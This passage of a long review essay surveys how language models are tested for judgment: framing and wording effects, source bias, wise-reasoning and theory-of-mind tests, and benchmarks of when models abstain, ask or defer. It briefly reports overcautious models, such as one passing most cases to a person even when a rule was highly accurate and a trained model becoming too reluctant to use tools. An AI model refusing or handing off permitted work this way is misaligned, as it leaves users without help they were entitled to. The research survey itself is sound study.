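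The prompts also told the models to ignore personal stories, so the test may have measured obedience. To address this, Chun and Elkins removed the rules against using such stories and placed the story among the relevant facts. The approval rate then rose by 2.4 points, with an interval from −1.1 to +5.8. They treat shifts of up to 3 points as negligible, but the interval extends well beyond that, so a modest effect can't be ruled out in this version. Seven of the eight models also usually broke the rules when the prompt directly ordered them to approve the application regardless.

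All nine cases had a clear right answer. In three extra cases without one, the average shift was 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The largest shift was 8.2 points, in an academic case that depended on whether a student had made "substantial progress". Its interval ran from −1.5 to +17.9, so it could be chance, but a story can most easily influence a decision in this kind of case.

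### Moral questions

Most moral questions have no rule comparable to a minimum credit score. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) tested GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 on such questions. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* that the first of their four experiments compared the models with 285 people on 13 moral dilemmas and nine problems that set self-interest against the good of a group.

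The clearest wording effect was a bias towards "no". In one dilemma, you are on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. One version of the question asks whether you leave the call to help, and the other asks whether you stay on the call rather than help, so answering "no" to both is contradictory. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that reversing questions like this changed people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average. For the four models, the average ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points.

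Cheung and colleagues also found a strong preference for inaction. When helping other people required the models to act, they chose to help about half the time. When it only required them to carry on as before, they chose to help 99.25% of the time. People chose to help about half the time in both situations. The models' preference isn't purely a framing effect, because doing something is different in substance from letting it happen, and some moral theories treat the difference as important. That justification doesn't apply to the bias towards "no", because both versions of the question offer the same two actions.

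Training as a chatbot seems to have caused both biases. Dolan reports that the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 showed them, but the version without this training did not, nor did Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments. Cheung and colleagues conclude that people's ratings of a chatbot's answers, which developers often use in this training, are not enough to detect or prevent such biases. They recommend also using methods from cognitive psychology to test for inconsistent answers.

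### The name attached to a statement

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, kept the text the same and changed who had supposedly written it. Four models produced 4,800 short statements on 24 subjects, such as healthcare and the war in Ukraine. The same models then rated how far they agreed with each statement, first with no author named and then with each of nine supposed authors, including "a person from China" and another language model. This gave 192,000 ratings.

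With no author named, average agreement was generally above 90%. Naming a person from China as the author lowered it in all four models. It fell most in DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese reasoning model, by 6.2 percentage points overall and 24.4 points on international politics. On that topic, agreement fell by 14.2 points in Grok 2, 4.5 in Mistral and 2.6 in OpenAI's o3-mini, though Mistral's fall was not statistically significant.

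Germani and Spitale call this an anti-Chinese bias, but one of their examples suggests a different explanation for DeepSeek Reasoner. Its agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence was 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". The reason it generated was that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle, the Chinese government's position that Taiwan is part of China. With another such statement, agreement fell from 50% to 0% when the prompt named DeepSeek itself as the author. Mentioning anything Chinese may have led the model to apply the government's position. That doesn't explain why the other three models also gave lower ratings, so a more general prejudice may also be involved.

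An author's identity can be useful evidence about whether a factual claim is true, but it is far less relevant to how much someone agrees with an argument they can read for themselves. A reader who relied on these ratings would not know that the ratings depended on the author's nationality.

### Why the results differ

Some models resisted one kind of framing but not another, so resistance to framing doesn't look like a single trait that a model either has or lacks. DeepSeek's reasoning models were largely insensitive to gains and losses in Ge and colleagues' gambles, and they explicitly dismissed the emotional stories in Chun and Elkins's cases. But DeepSeek Reasoner reacted more than any other model to an author's nationality. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also in Ge and colleagues' resistant group, but the wording changed its advice in about a third of Zhang and colleagues' scenarios.

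"Framing" covers several different changes to a prompt. Gain and loss wording describes the same outcomes in two ways. A hardship story adds facts that the rules exclude, an author's name adds a fact that might be relevant, and reversing a yes-or-no question changes what each answer means. By a strict definition, only gain and loss wording and question reversal reword a problem without changing its substance. A model could easily learn to disregard hardship stories without learning that a 60% chance of success is the same as a 40% chance of failure.

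A clear rule also leaves less room for wording to matter. A credit score of 672 is below a threshold of 680 however the applicant describes their life. Someone asking whether to start a treatment with a 60% chance of success gives the model no rule and doesn't mention side effects or their own priorities. "Uncertain" and a cautious "no" are both reasonable answers, so a small change in wording can move the model from one to the other. This would explain why 98% of the changes that Zhang and colleagues found involved "uncertain". Researchers could test this explanation directly by giving models the same loan application twice, once with a fixed threshold and once with an instruction to use their judgment, and comparing the effect of the wording.

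Reasoning before answering probably helps most when there is something to calculate. A model that works out the expected value of two gambles will get the same result however the prompt describes them. Calculation can't settle whether a treatment is worth trying or whether to agree with a statement about Taiwan. DeepSeek Reasoner's extra reasoning seems to have produced a justification for treating the author's nationality as relevant.

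Newer models are not consistently less affected by framing. GPT-5 changed its recommendations slightly more often than the older GPT-4.1-mini, though far less often than GPT-4o-mini. None of these experiments tested the strongest models of late 2026, so current models may do better. A model's training may matter more than its age, since training in mathematics seems to reduce some framing effects and training as a chatbot seems to create others.

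Models may also have seen the classic problems, along with the usual human answers and explanations of why those answers are mistaken. Binz and Schulz found that GPT-3 did well on some well-known problems but much worse after small changes to the text. Suri and colleagues found that ChatGPT consistently got the Linda problem, a famous question about probability, wrong. One of them described the mistake in a widely read social media post, and the next day ChatGPT answered correctly. They used new problems from then on.

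Familiarity might also make a framing effect larger. In the November 2026 experiment, almost all of the gap that remained in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o after they read cards came from the disease scenario, which closely resembles a famous problem by Tversky and Kahneman. Without it, GPT-4.1's gap was at most one point. The models may have reproduced the usual human answer to a familiar problem. But this was also the only scenario in which people died, so its subject may have mattered more than its familiarity. Familiarity doesn't seem to explain Chun and Elkins's result, because the stories still had almost no effect with unusual thresholds, such as a credit score of 723, in place of the standard ones.

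### Whether framing resistance is separate from calibration

None of these framing experiments also measured the models' calibration, so they can't show whether better-calibrated models are less affected by framing. Zhang and colleagues came closest by asking models to rate their confidence in each recommendation from 1 to 5. But they didn't check whether confident recommendations were more often right, and most of their scenarios have no right answer.

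Their figures show that steady confidence differs from steady advice. Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence moved by an average of 1.57 points between the two wordings, more than twice as much as any other model's, but its recommendations changed about as often as GPT-5's. GPT-4o-mini changed its recommendations most often, but its confidence moved by only 0.62 points. The correlation between the two measures was about 0.01 across the seven models, though with so few models even a correlation of 0.7 could be due to chance.

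Calibration and resistance to framing seem to be largely independent in people, since they had almost no correlation in the A-DMC and only a weak one in Merkle and colleagues' battery. On medical cases, GPT-4 handled false positives well but changed its advice on surgery when the wording changed, which suggests that a model can also be good at one and poor at the other. But this is only one model, and the false-positive question tested its use of base rates rather than its calibration.

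Whether a framing effect harms calibration may depend on what the wording changes. A model's probabilities could remain perfectly calibrated if the wording changes only its advice, but not if the wording changes the probabilities themselves. Suppose a model gives a group of patients a 70% chance of recovery under one wording and a 50% chance under another. The same patients recover either way, so at least one of those forecasts must be miscalibrated.

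To settle the question for advice, researchers would need to give many models both a framing test and a set of forecasting questions with known outcomes. With 20 models, the correlation between the two scores would have to be above about 0.44 to be statistically significant. That threshold holds only if the models are independent of one another, which is doubtful when many come from the same few companies.

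## Tests of wise reasoning and perspective-taking

A model that gives the same advice however a question is worded could still handle a family quarrel badly, for example by considering only the user's side. Tests of rational choice seldom cover such problems. In the social-norms component of the A-DMC, people guess how many others approve of a behaviour, but they don't have to decide what to do when people disagree. Psychologists who study wisdom have developed tests of how people reason about such disagreements, and researchers have started to give similar tests to language models.

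### Problems that calculation can't settle

The pesticide problem in the A-DMC lists two options, with every outcome and its probability. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) points out that many important decisions don't come in this form. It calls a problem intractable if analytical methods, such as maximising expected value, can't solve it.

One reason is that the values at stake may have no common scale. In one of their examples, Willa's children are arguing about money, and she advises them to compromise now to protect their relationship later. No formula converts a good relationship with a sister into a sum of money, and a consistency test wouldn't help, because Willa could just as consistently put the money first. A choice may also change what a person wants, as becoming a parent often does, which leaves it unclear whether to go by present values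 or future ones. In other cases nobody can list the possible outcomes, or the situation is too unusual for past experience to give a probability.

Wisdom researchers therefore examine how people think about such problems. An earlier draft by Johnson and colleagues summarises the main theories. The Wise Reasoning Model has four elements: intellectual humility (knowing the limits of one's knowledge), seeking out other people's viewpoints, integrating those viewpoints, and recognising uncertainty and change. The Common Wisdom Model tries to capture what several theories share. It has a moral half, which includes balancing one's own interests with other people's and pursuing the common good, and a metacognitive half, which includes considering context, several perspectives, long-term effects and the limits of one's knowledge.

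The moral half affects what a test would reward. A skilled con artist could do well on most of the Wise Reasoning Model, because he studies his victims' point of view, knows what he doesn't know and adapts when circumstances change.

Johnson and colleagues emphasise metacognition because rules of thumb conflict. "Look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost" are both sometimes good advice, so a wise person has to work out which one fits, find the information it requires, and check that the result makes sense. In another example, a leading cardiologist realises that she doesn't understand a patient's symptoms, consults a junior colleague who knows the patient's history, and adopts the colleague's view.

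### Scoring people's reasoning

Psychologists first measured wise reasoning by rating what people say about a dilemma. Robson (2024), in *Dear AI*, describes a version by the psychologist Igor Grossmann that uses letters to the advice column Dear Abby. In one letter, a wife complains that her new husband insists that they go to bed at the same time. Participants say aloud what they think will happen next, why, and what the couple should do. Trained raters score each answer for qualities such as humility, recognition of change, attention to other perspectives and search for compromise.

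This takes a lot of work. Brienza, Kung and colleagues (2018) note in *Wisdom, Bias, and Balance* that such studies are usually limited to about 150 people. They also note that researchers use different scoring rules for different kinds of situation, which makes results hard to compare.

Brienza, Grossmann and colleagues designed the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale (SWIS) as a cheaper alternative. People recall a recent conflict, perhaps with a friend or colleague, and answer questions that help them remember details, such as what they were doing when it happened. They then rate 21 statements about how they handled it, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("very much"). The table paraphrases one statement from each of the scale's five parts, taken from *Southerners Are Wiser Than Northerners Regarding Interpersonal Conflicts in China*, and gives the reliabilities reported in *The Wise Mind Balances the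 Abstract and the Concrete*.

| Part of the scale | Example | Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Other people's perspectives | Talking to the other person about what the two of you might have in common | 0.78–0.86 |
| Change and different outcomes | Looking for new solutions as things developed | 0.77–0.86 |
| Intellectual humility | Checking whether your own opinion might be wrong | 0.67–0.84 |
| Compromise | Considering first whether a compromise was possible | 0.82–0.87 |
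| An outsider's view | Wondering how it would look to somebody watching | 0.85–0.89 |

Asking people about a real event seems to reduce flattering answers. In data from 4,463 people, Brienza and colleagues found that SWIS scores appeared to be independent of self-deception and of wanting to make a good impression, whereas scores on questionnaires about general wisdom were not. *Wise reasoning, intergroup positivity, and attitude polarization across contexts* reports that SWIS scores also agreed with observers' ratings of how people reasoned about conflicts between groups.

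People with higher SWIS scores managed their emotions better and struck more of a balance between cooperating and protecting their own interests. Robson reports that scores from rated reflections predicted wellbeing better than IQ alone did, and that high scorers described happier relationships and greater satisfaction with life. Most of this evidence is self-reported. People can also be satisfied with their lives without having decided well, and these studies offer no evidence comparable to the A-DMC's on evictions and lost jobs.

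### Wiser about other people's problems

Grossmann and Ethan Kross found in 2014 that people reason more wisely about a friend's troubles than about their own. Psychologists call this Solomon's paradox, after the biblical king who gave others good advice but managed his own life badly. The Association for Psychological Science's *The (Paradoxical) Wisdom of Solomon* describes one of their experiments, in which people thought about a betrayal that had happened either to them or to a friend. Some asked themselves why "I" felt this way, while others used "he" or "she", even when thinking about themselves. Those who considered their own betrayal in the third person reasoned as wisely as those who considered a friend's.

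A small change in instructions can remove the difference between how wisely people reason about their own conflicts and about other people's, which suggests that people often have the ability to reason wisely but don't use it. A score from one kind of problem may also not apply to another. A test made up entirely of letters from strangers could overestimate how wisely someone handles their own conflicts.

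### What the scores leave uncertain

Wise reasoning varies a great deal within the same person. The full SWIS has an alpha above 0.90, but *Awe and Wise Reasoning* reports a correlation of only 0.48 between scores two years apart. The alpha is high partly because all 21 answers concern one conflict, so it reflects how precisely the scale measures a person's reasoning on that occasion. If the 0.48 reflects differences between occasions, the standard formula for lengthening a test implies that a tester would have to ask each person about five separate conflicts to measure their usual reasoning with a reliability of 0.8.

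A person's average wise reasoning score may not be very informative, even when it covers many occasions. Grossmann, Gerlach and Denissen (2016), in *Wise reasoning in the face of everyday life challenges*, collected people's daily reflections on their problems. People's overall levels of wise reasoning had few links to the complexity of their emotions or to their habit of rethinking a situation to feel better about it.

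The scoring also depends on values. Someone whose colleague keeps taking credit for their work may have good reason to stop looking for a compromise, but would lose points for doing so. The claim that southern Chinese people are "wiser" than northerners rests on SWIS answers, and it would be just as accurate to say that southerners reported more of the behaviour the scale's designers approve of. Glück, König and colleagues (2013) compared several established measures in *How to measure wisdom* and warned that they rest on quite different definitions, so a study's results may depend heavily on which measure the researchers choose.

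*Awe and Wise Reasoning* and *The Psychological Mechanisms Underlying Solomon's Paradox* asked people how useful each wise-reasoning strategy would be, rather than how much they had used it. Those answers measure approval of wise reasoning, and people may approve of it without doing it. This distinction is especially important for language models because their training data includes a great deal of text about what people approve of.

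### A proposal for testing wise machines

Johnson, Grossmann and colleagues propose a benchmark based on the rated reflections. They accept that calibration tests are well developed and easier to score, but argue that these tests use well-defined tasks and miss the richness of everyday problems.

Johnson and colleagues propose testing models on new, detailed dilemmas, since models may have been trained on published ones. The model would reflect on what to do next, and raters would score both its reasoning and its conclusion against criteria set in advance. The raters could be experts, or other models if the scores converged. Some dilemmas would concern the AI's own conduct, such as whether to carry out an ethically debatable request. Johnson and colleagues also argue that no benchmark can replace real-world experience, so people should introduce such systems slowly.

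Johnson and colleagues themselves cite evidence that models' explanations often don't match the process that produced their answers, which makes the reasoning hard to score. Raters would be scoring a written justification, but the model might have reached its recommendation some other way. People also invent reasons after the fact. Agreement between human and model raters wouldn't solve the problem, because both might give an answer a high score for the same phrases.

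### Models' scores on wisdom and advice

In an informal trial in 2024, models did roughly as well as people. At Robson's request, Grossmann gave Dear Abby letters to GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus, and assistants rated the answers. Grossmann called the analysis "quick and dirty". For the bedtime letter, GPT-4 scored 2 out of 3 for recognising change, seeking compromise and predicting how the conflict might end, but 0 for humility and for considering different perspectives.

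Later models get much better marks. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experienced advice-givers compared AI replies to 300 popular Reddit posts with the highest-rated human replies, without knowing which was which. They preferred the replies from both GPT-4o and GPT-5, by a wider margin when they considered long-term benefit, though they could only guess at that benefit. They also rated the replies on qualities including warmth, clarity and competence, and GPT-4o beat the generally more capable GPT-5 on most of them.

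Models also do well on questionnaires and multiple-choice tests. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, report that six models averaged 81% on five such tests, compared with 56% for people. In *Aristotelian Virtue Profiling of LLMs through Ethical Dilemmas* (2026), nine model families averaged 90.4 out of 100 for practical wisdom. GPT scored 92.3 and Llama 87.4, so the test hardly distinguishes between models that otherwise differ greatly.

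The clearest evidence that questionnaire scores can mislead comes from a study of disability assessments, *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (2026). Models and human experts read about people with neurodevelopmental disorders, rated how well each person functioned and decided whether to certify them for benefits. They also completed a questionnaire on intellectual humility. The models averaged 41.4 and the experts 29.0, a difference of about one and a half times the spread among the experts. But the models' decisions were no more consistent with their own ratings of how people functioned than the experts' decisions were with theirs.

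The models' humility scores were very similar, so a relationship with consistency would have been hard to detect among them alone. The experts' scores varied four times as much, but they had no connection with consistency either. The questionnaire may therefore be a poor measure of humility in practice, for people as well as models.

### Knowing what someone believes and using it

Perspective-taking means working out how a situation looks to someone else, then using that understanding in a judgment. Psychologists call the ability to work out other people's beliefs, intentions and feelings theory of mind. Suppose Grace dreads her fiftieth birthday but hasn't told her husband, who throws her a surprise party. A model might correctly say that he didn't know how she felt and still call him inconsiderate. Several recent tests score the two steps separately.

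*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) is a set of 1,147 two-sentence stories written with the help of language models. It includes only stories that all three human checkers judged valid. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The first question is whether Mary is likely to know about the mould, and the second is whether she will pay or report it. For the third, the model is told that she paid and has to judge whether that was reasonable. Guessing would get 50% on each question. A later version of the paper added GPT-5.

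| Model | What the person knows | What the person will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

GPT-4o did far worse than guessing on the last question. It usually judged Mary as if she knew about the mould, though it had correctly said that she didn't. Asking it to think step by step raised its score only to 39.2%. In another story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o reasoned that the neighbour would keep away because of the snake, which the neighbour couldn't have known about.

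The failure may be partly due to an ambiguous question. "Was that reasonable?" could mean whether buying mouldy crisps is a good idea, rather than whether Mary was at fault. When Gu and colleagues added the model's own answer about what Mary knew to the prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on this question rose from 24.9% to 84.1%. But GPT-4o's rose only to 42.2%, and the question about what Mary will do isn't ambiguous in this way.

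In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) measured how much of this lost ability they could recover in three smaller models. On the same stories, Llama-3.1-8B answered 99.4% of the questions about knowledge correctly, but only 28.9% of those about behaviour. A reminder raised its behaviour score to 63.2%. Giving it a similar question with the answer raised that score to 66.0%, but lowered its score on judging whether people had acted reasonably from 26.2% to 14.0%. Saxena and colleagues recommend reporting the two abilities separately, because Llama's overall score of 51.5% hides the gap between them. *Jev-ToM* (2026) also treats applying a mental state as a distinct demand.

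The size of the gap depends on the test. On another benchmark, OpenToM, the three models' gaps ranged from −0.8 to 8.5 percentage points. Results can also differ on the same test. Gu and colleagues had reported 88.1%, 38.5% and 54.6% for Llama-3.1-8B on the three SimpleToM questions. Saxena and colleagues used whichever answer the model assigned the higher probability, which may explain some of the difference.

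Models that reason before answering may have overcome much of the problem. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026) scores what models do, including whether they withhold information from others. When allowed to reason first, even older models did well at modelling other minds, and several recent ones matched people at tracking their own knowledge. The strongest models of late 2026 therefore may not repeat GPT-5's results on SimpleToM.

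How much needing a reminder should count against a model depends on how theory of mind is defined. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) describes it as the capacity to use both quick rules of thumb and effortful reasoning, flexibly and effectively. By that standard, a model that considers Mary's knowledge only when prompted falls short, even if it then answers well. This matters because Grace would be unlikely to remind a chatbot to consider what her husband knew.

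Models can also treat themselves and others differently, though not quite as in Solomon's paradox. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), two models departed from Bayes' rule in their own estimates, then criticised another person's reasoning as inaccurate and immoral for doing the same. The two tasks used different but equivalent scenarios, and the paper acknowledges that the models may have been responding to different contexts rather than contradicting themselves.

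### Detecting imitated wisdom

A model could learn to produce the phrases that raters reward without making better judgments. Models can identify the kinds of thinking people admire. In *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition*, two versions of ChatGPT rated careful thought above intuition about as strongly as people did, with average ratings within 0.62 and 0.44 points of theirs on an 11-point scale. One researcher told Scientific American that a model "had learned to pretend to be Dr. Appiah", referring to the philosopher and newspaper ethics columnist Kwame Anthony Appiah.

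Some scoring methods make wise reasoning easy to imitate. *Modeling Wise Decision Making* (2025) describes a system that uses word lists to detect perspective-taking and humility in people's answers. A model could score highly by writing "I may be wrong" and "from her point of view" in every reply. Human raters are harder to fool, but they also see only the text.

Testers can find out whether raters are rewarding the reasons or the recommendation by varying the two separately. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) uses this design to study how people rely on AI advisers. For each of 18 everyday dilemmas, GPT-5.5 wrote four short replies, one for each pairing of two options with two values. It based each reply on the assigned value, even when that value wouldn't normally support the option.

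Testers could check raters by having them score good and bad advice, each written in both wise-sounding and plain language. Suppose good advice scores 8 out of 10 when it sounds wise and 5 when it is plain, while bad advice scores 7 and 4. Wise-sounding language then adds three points and better advice adds only one, so a high rating mostly reflects style. Testers would need to fix the scoring before using it to evaluate models.

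To test the model itself, testers could change one relevant fact and check whether the advice changes. In a second version of Grace's story, she told her husband last week that she didn't want a party. A model that considers his perspective should blame him more here. A model that blames him in both versions gets half of the individual questions right, but it would score zero if testers gave credit only when both answers in a pair were correct. A model that guessed would get a quarter of the pairs right.

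Pairs also make scoring depend less on values. People may disagree about how much blame the husband deserves for the party, but nearly everyone would agree that he deserves more if he knew. Testers can score the direction of the change without deciding how much blame is right. They would also need pairs in which only an irrelevant detail changes, such as the colour of the balloons, to catch models that change their advice at random.

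The same method can test whether a model avoids wise-sounding advice when that advice is wrong. Johnson and colleagues note that Willa would reconsider her usual advice to compromise if one of her children were taking advantage of the other. A model that recommended compromise in both cases would get the top score for compromise on a conventional scale, even though its advice didn't account for the most important fact. Cases that include or omit a crucial piece of information can test humility, since a model that expresses the same doubt in both doesn't help the reader.

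Imitation might not matter if the advice is good, since a model that passed many new pairs would be useful whether or not it reasoned like a wise person. But a model that has learned only the phrases is dangerous, because it will sound just as wise when it gives bad advice, such as telling someone to compromise with a partner who is stealing from them.

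## Tests of when to abstain, ask or defer

Good judgment sometimes means giving no answer, or using someone else's. The cardiologist in Johnson and colleagues' example adopted her junior colleague's view. Language models face similar choices. For example, a dog owner might tell a chatbot that her vet has prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and ask how much to give. The answer depends on the dog's weight, which she hasn't mentioned.

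The model could abstain by saying it can't give a dose, ask for the animal's weight, or defer by telling the user to call the vet. If it has already suggested a dose and the vet disagrees, it could revise its view. These acts require different abilities, so a model may do one well and another badly.

### The decision rule

Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point, a wrong answer costs 4 and silence is worth 0. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is:

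p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4

This is above zero only when *p* is above 80%, so a model that is less confident than that should stay silent.

If the model can also consult an expert who is right 90% of the time, but loses 0.2 points for doing so, consulting has an expected score of 0.9 − 4 × 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.3. The model should then answer alone only if 5p − 4 is more than 0.3, which raises the threshold to 86%.

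| Model's chance of being right | Answer alone | Stay silent | Consult the expert | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | −0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | Consult |
| 82% | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 | Consult |
| 90% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | Answer alone |

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) gives a general confidence threshold of q − γ/L for answering rather than consulting an expert, where *q* is the expert's accuracy, *γ* is the penalty for consulting and *L* is the difference in value between a right and a wrong answer. Here, *q* = 0.9, *γ* = 0.2 and *L* = 5, so the threshold is 0.86.

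Calibration helps with only one input to this decision, the model's chance of being right. The others are the stakes and the expert's reliability. A perfectly calibrated model would still make bad decisions if it used the wrong confidence threshold. If a wrong answer lost 1 point instead of 4, the model should answer alone whenever it was more than 80% confident, and otherwise consult the expert. If a wrong answer lost 19 points, consulting this expert would score −1.2 on average, so the model should abstain unless it was more than 95% confident.

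A model shouldn't always defer on the questions it finds hardest. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that the best rule is to defer when the expert's advantage is worth more than the penalty for asking. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering an obscure question correctly and the expert has a 52% chance. If that advantage is worth 0.1 points and the penalty for asking is 0.2, the model should answer the question itself. Handing over a task also helps less once the model has taken steps that nobody can undo.

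### Questions with no good answer

Most abstention tests use questions that nobody could answer properly from the information given. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 such questions. Some rest on a false premise or have no known answer. Others depend on personal opinion, on events since the model's training, or on details the user left out. The researchers created some of the questions by deleting everything but the final question from ordinary maths and science problems.

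The main score is the percentage of these unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. A model that always abstained would score 100%, so the benchmark also includes answerable questions and checks how many abstentions were justified. Most abstentions were justified, so the usual mistake was answering unanswerable questions.

Larger versions of Meta's Llama models abstained no more reliably than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they came from, and often made up the missing details. Their written reasoning sometimes included doubts before a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models could fail to abstain even when their internal states indicated that a problem was unsolvable.

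These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones, but the probable cause could still apply. In a series of models released at successive stages of training, abstention mostly improved during the early stages, then got worse when training rewarded answers that a program could verify. If training rewards only correct answers, a wrong guess scores no lower than abstaining.

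The scoring has two weaknesses. A small language model classifies each response as an abstention or not, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Its instructions, which *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reprints, include the label for whether the tested model should have abstained, which could bias the classification. The benchmark also gives equal credit for "I don't know" and for asking how much the dog weighs, although only the question helps the owner work out a dose.

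*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) scores asking and abstaining separately. Its 3,652 questions are for models that can use tools, such as a weather service or a database. For each question, the model can answer directly, call a tool, ask a follow-up question, or admit that it can't answer. Answering directly is always wrong, because every question needs information that the model doesn't have.

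Ross and colleagues started with questions that a model should answer by calling a tool. They removed a necessary detail from some, which the model should then ask for, and replaced others with related questions that the tool couldn't answer. For example, a model with access to a database of student records might have to say that it can't look up grades.

GPT-4 Turbo chose correctly 64% of the time and GPT-4o 61% on a sample of 300 questions. Openly available models scored between 43% and 51% on the full set, where always calling a tool would score about 35%. Of these, Llama 3.1 8B chose to call a tool 67% of the time when the prompt offered none. Qwen models did this much less often, but they almost never responded that they couldn't answer.

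Training can make a model too cautious. When Ross and colleagues added examples of all these situations to a small model's training, its score rose from 48% to 68%. But its score on a separate test of calling tools correctly fell from 58% to 52%, because it had become too reluctant to use them.

### Scoring confidence by the decisions it supports

Neither benchmark accounts for stakes. *BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) does so with the Behavioral Alignment Score, which measures how useful a model's stated confidence would be to people with different tolerances for error. A right answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t), where *t* is the confidence a user requires before accepting an answer. When *t* is 80%, a wrong answer scores −4, as in the example above.

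The score assumes that each user accepts an answer if the model's stated confidence *s* is at least *t*, and averages the results over every value of *t* from 0 to 1. This gives:

right answer: s

wrong answer: s + ln(1 − s)

Under BAS, a wrong answer scores −0.19 at 50% confidence, −1.40 at 90% and −3.62 at 99%. As with the Brier score, a model gets the best expected score by stating its true chance of being right. A fixed penalty for wrong answers, like the one in the AA-Omniscience knowledge test, assumes one level of stakes. BAS weights every threshold equally, which is also debatable, since a hospital would care mainly about the high ones. Wu and colleagues therefore let testers change the weights.

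On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, all 12 models had BAS scores below zero, so users would have done better on average by ignoring them. All 12 scored above zero on medical exam questions. BAS also distinguished models with similar calibration errors. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had similar accuracy (19% and 20%) and calibration error (68% and 69%), but Llama's BAS score was −2.97 and Mistral's was −1.26. Llama gave more of its wrong answers with near-total confidence.

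Correcting Llama's confidence with data from other questions raised its score to 0.02. This sounds like a big improvement, but a model that is right 19.4% of the time would get the same score by stating 19.4% for every answer:

0.194 + 0.806 × ln(0.806) ≈ 0.02

Like Ana's forecasts, confidence of this kind is calibrated but doesn't show which answers to trust.

*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) points out that the penalty is so steep that a single wrong answer can dominate the total. One error at 99.99% confidence cancels out about nine right answers at 90%. BAS also doesn't test whether a model would abstain, because it applies the decision rule for the model, much as some forecasting benchmarks turn a model's forecasts into bets.

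### Telling right answers from wrong ones

*Measuring the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) applies to language models a measure psychologists use to test whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Like the resolution of a set of forecasts, this is separate from calibration.

People who are better at a task also tend to have more informative confidence, because they have more to go on. Psychologists measure skill at telling two kinds of item apart with a number called *d′*, which is zero for someone who is guessing. Meta-*d′* is the *d′* that someone with perfect insight into their own answers would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing meta-*d′* by *d′* adjusts for skill and shows how much of the available information the ratings reflect. A model with a *d′* of 2 and a meta-*d′* of 1.4 has a ratio of 0.7, where a ratio of 1 would mean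 that its confidence is as informative as its skill allows.

Servajean and Servajean tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three tasks: judging whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. The ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90. GPT-5 was much better than the other two models at the missing-word task, with a *d′* more than twice that of either, but its ratio wasn't clearly higher, so it wasn't clearly better at knowing when it was right.

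They then told the models that one of the two possible answers carried a high risk. GPT-5 consistently became more reluctant to give the risky answer, and the other models usually did too. Signal detection theory, the source of these measures, describes this caution with a criterion *c*, which is zero when a model favours neither answer. GPT-5's criterion moved at least 0.6 from zero in the cautious direction on every task. For a model with a *d′* of 2, a shift from 0 to 0.6 cuts the rate at which it wrongly gives the risky answer from 16% to 5%, and the rate at which it rightly gives that answer from 84% to 66%.

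So models can become more cautious when a prompt mentions risk. But the experiment checked only the direction of the change, so a model that changed in the right direction could still be far too cautious or not cautious enough. The models also couldn't abstain or ask for help.

### Whether models weigh costs and experts

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) estimated eight models' thresholds for deferring to a person. The models predicted real human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan. Each prompt gave the accuracy of a simple rule for similar cases, such as 91%. The model made its prediction and then either acted on it or passed the case to a person. Its threshold is the stated accuracy at which it would hand over half the cases.

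The thresholds ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to more than 100% for Llama 3.3 70B, which usually passed cases on even when the rule was very accurate. Size didn't explain the differences. GPT-5-nano's threshold was 91%, far above GPT-5-mini's, but the smaller of two Qwen models had a lower threshold (56%) than the larger one (81%).

A model's threshold also had little relation to its apparent estimate of its own accuracy. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred that estimate from how often each model passed cases on when the prompt left out the accuracy figure. Mixtral 8x7B behaved as if it were right 97% of the time, while the models' real accuracy was 75% to 80%. It was still one of the most cautious models, so measuring its overconfidence alone would have wrongly suggested that it acted too readily.

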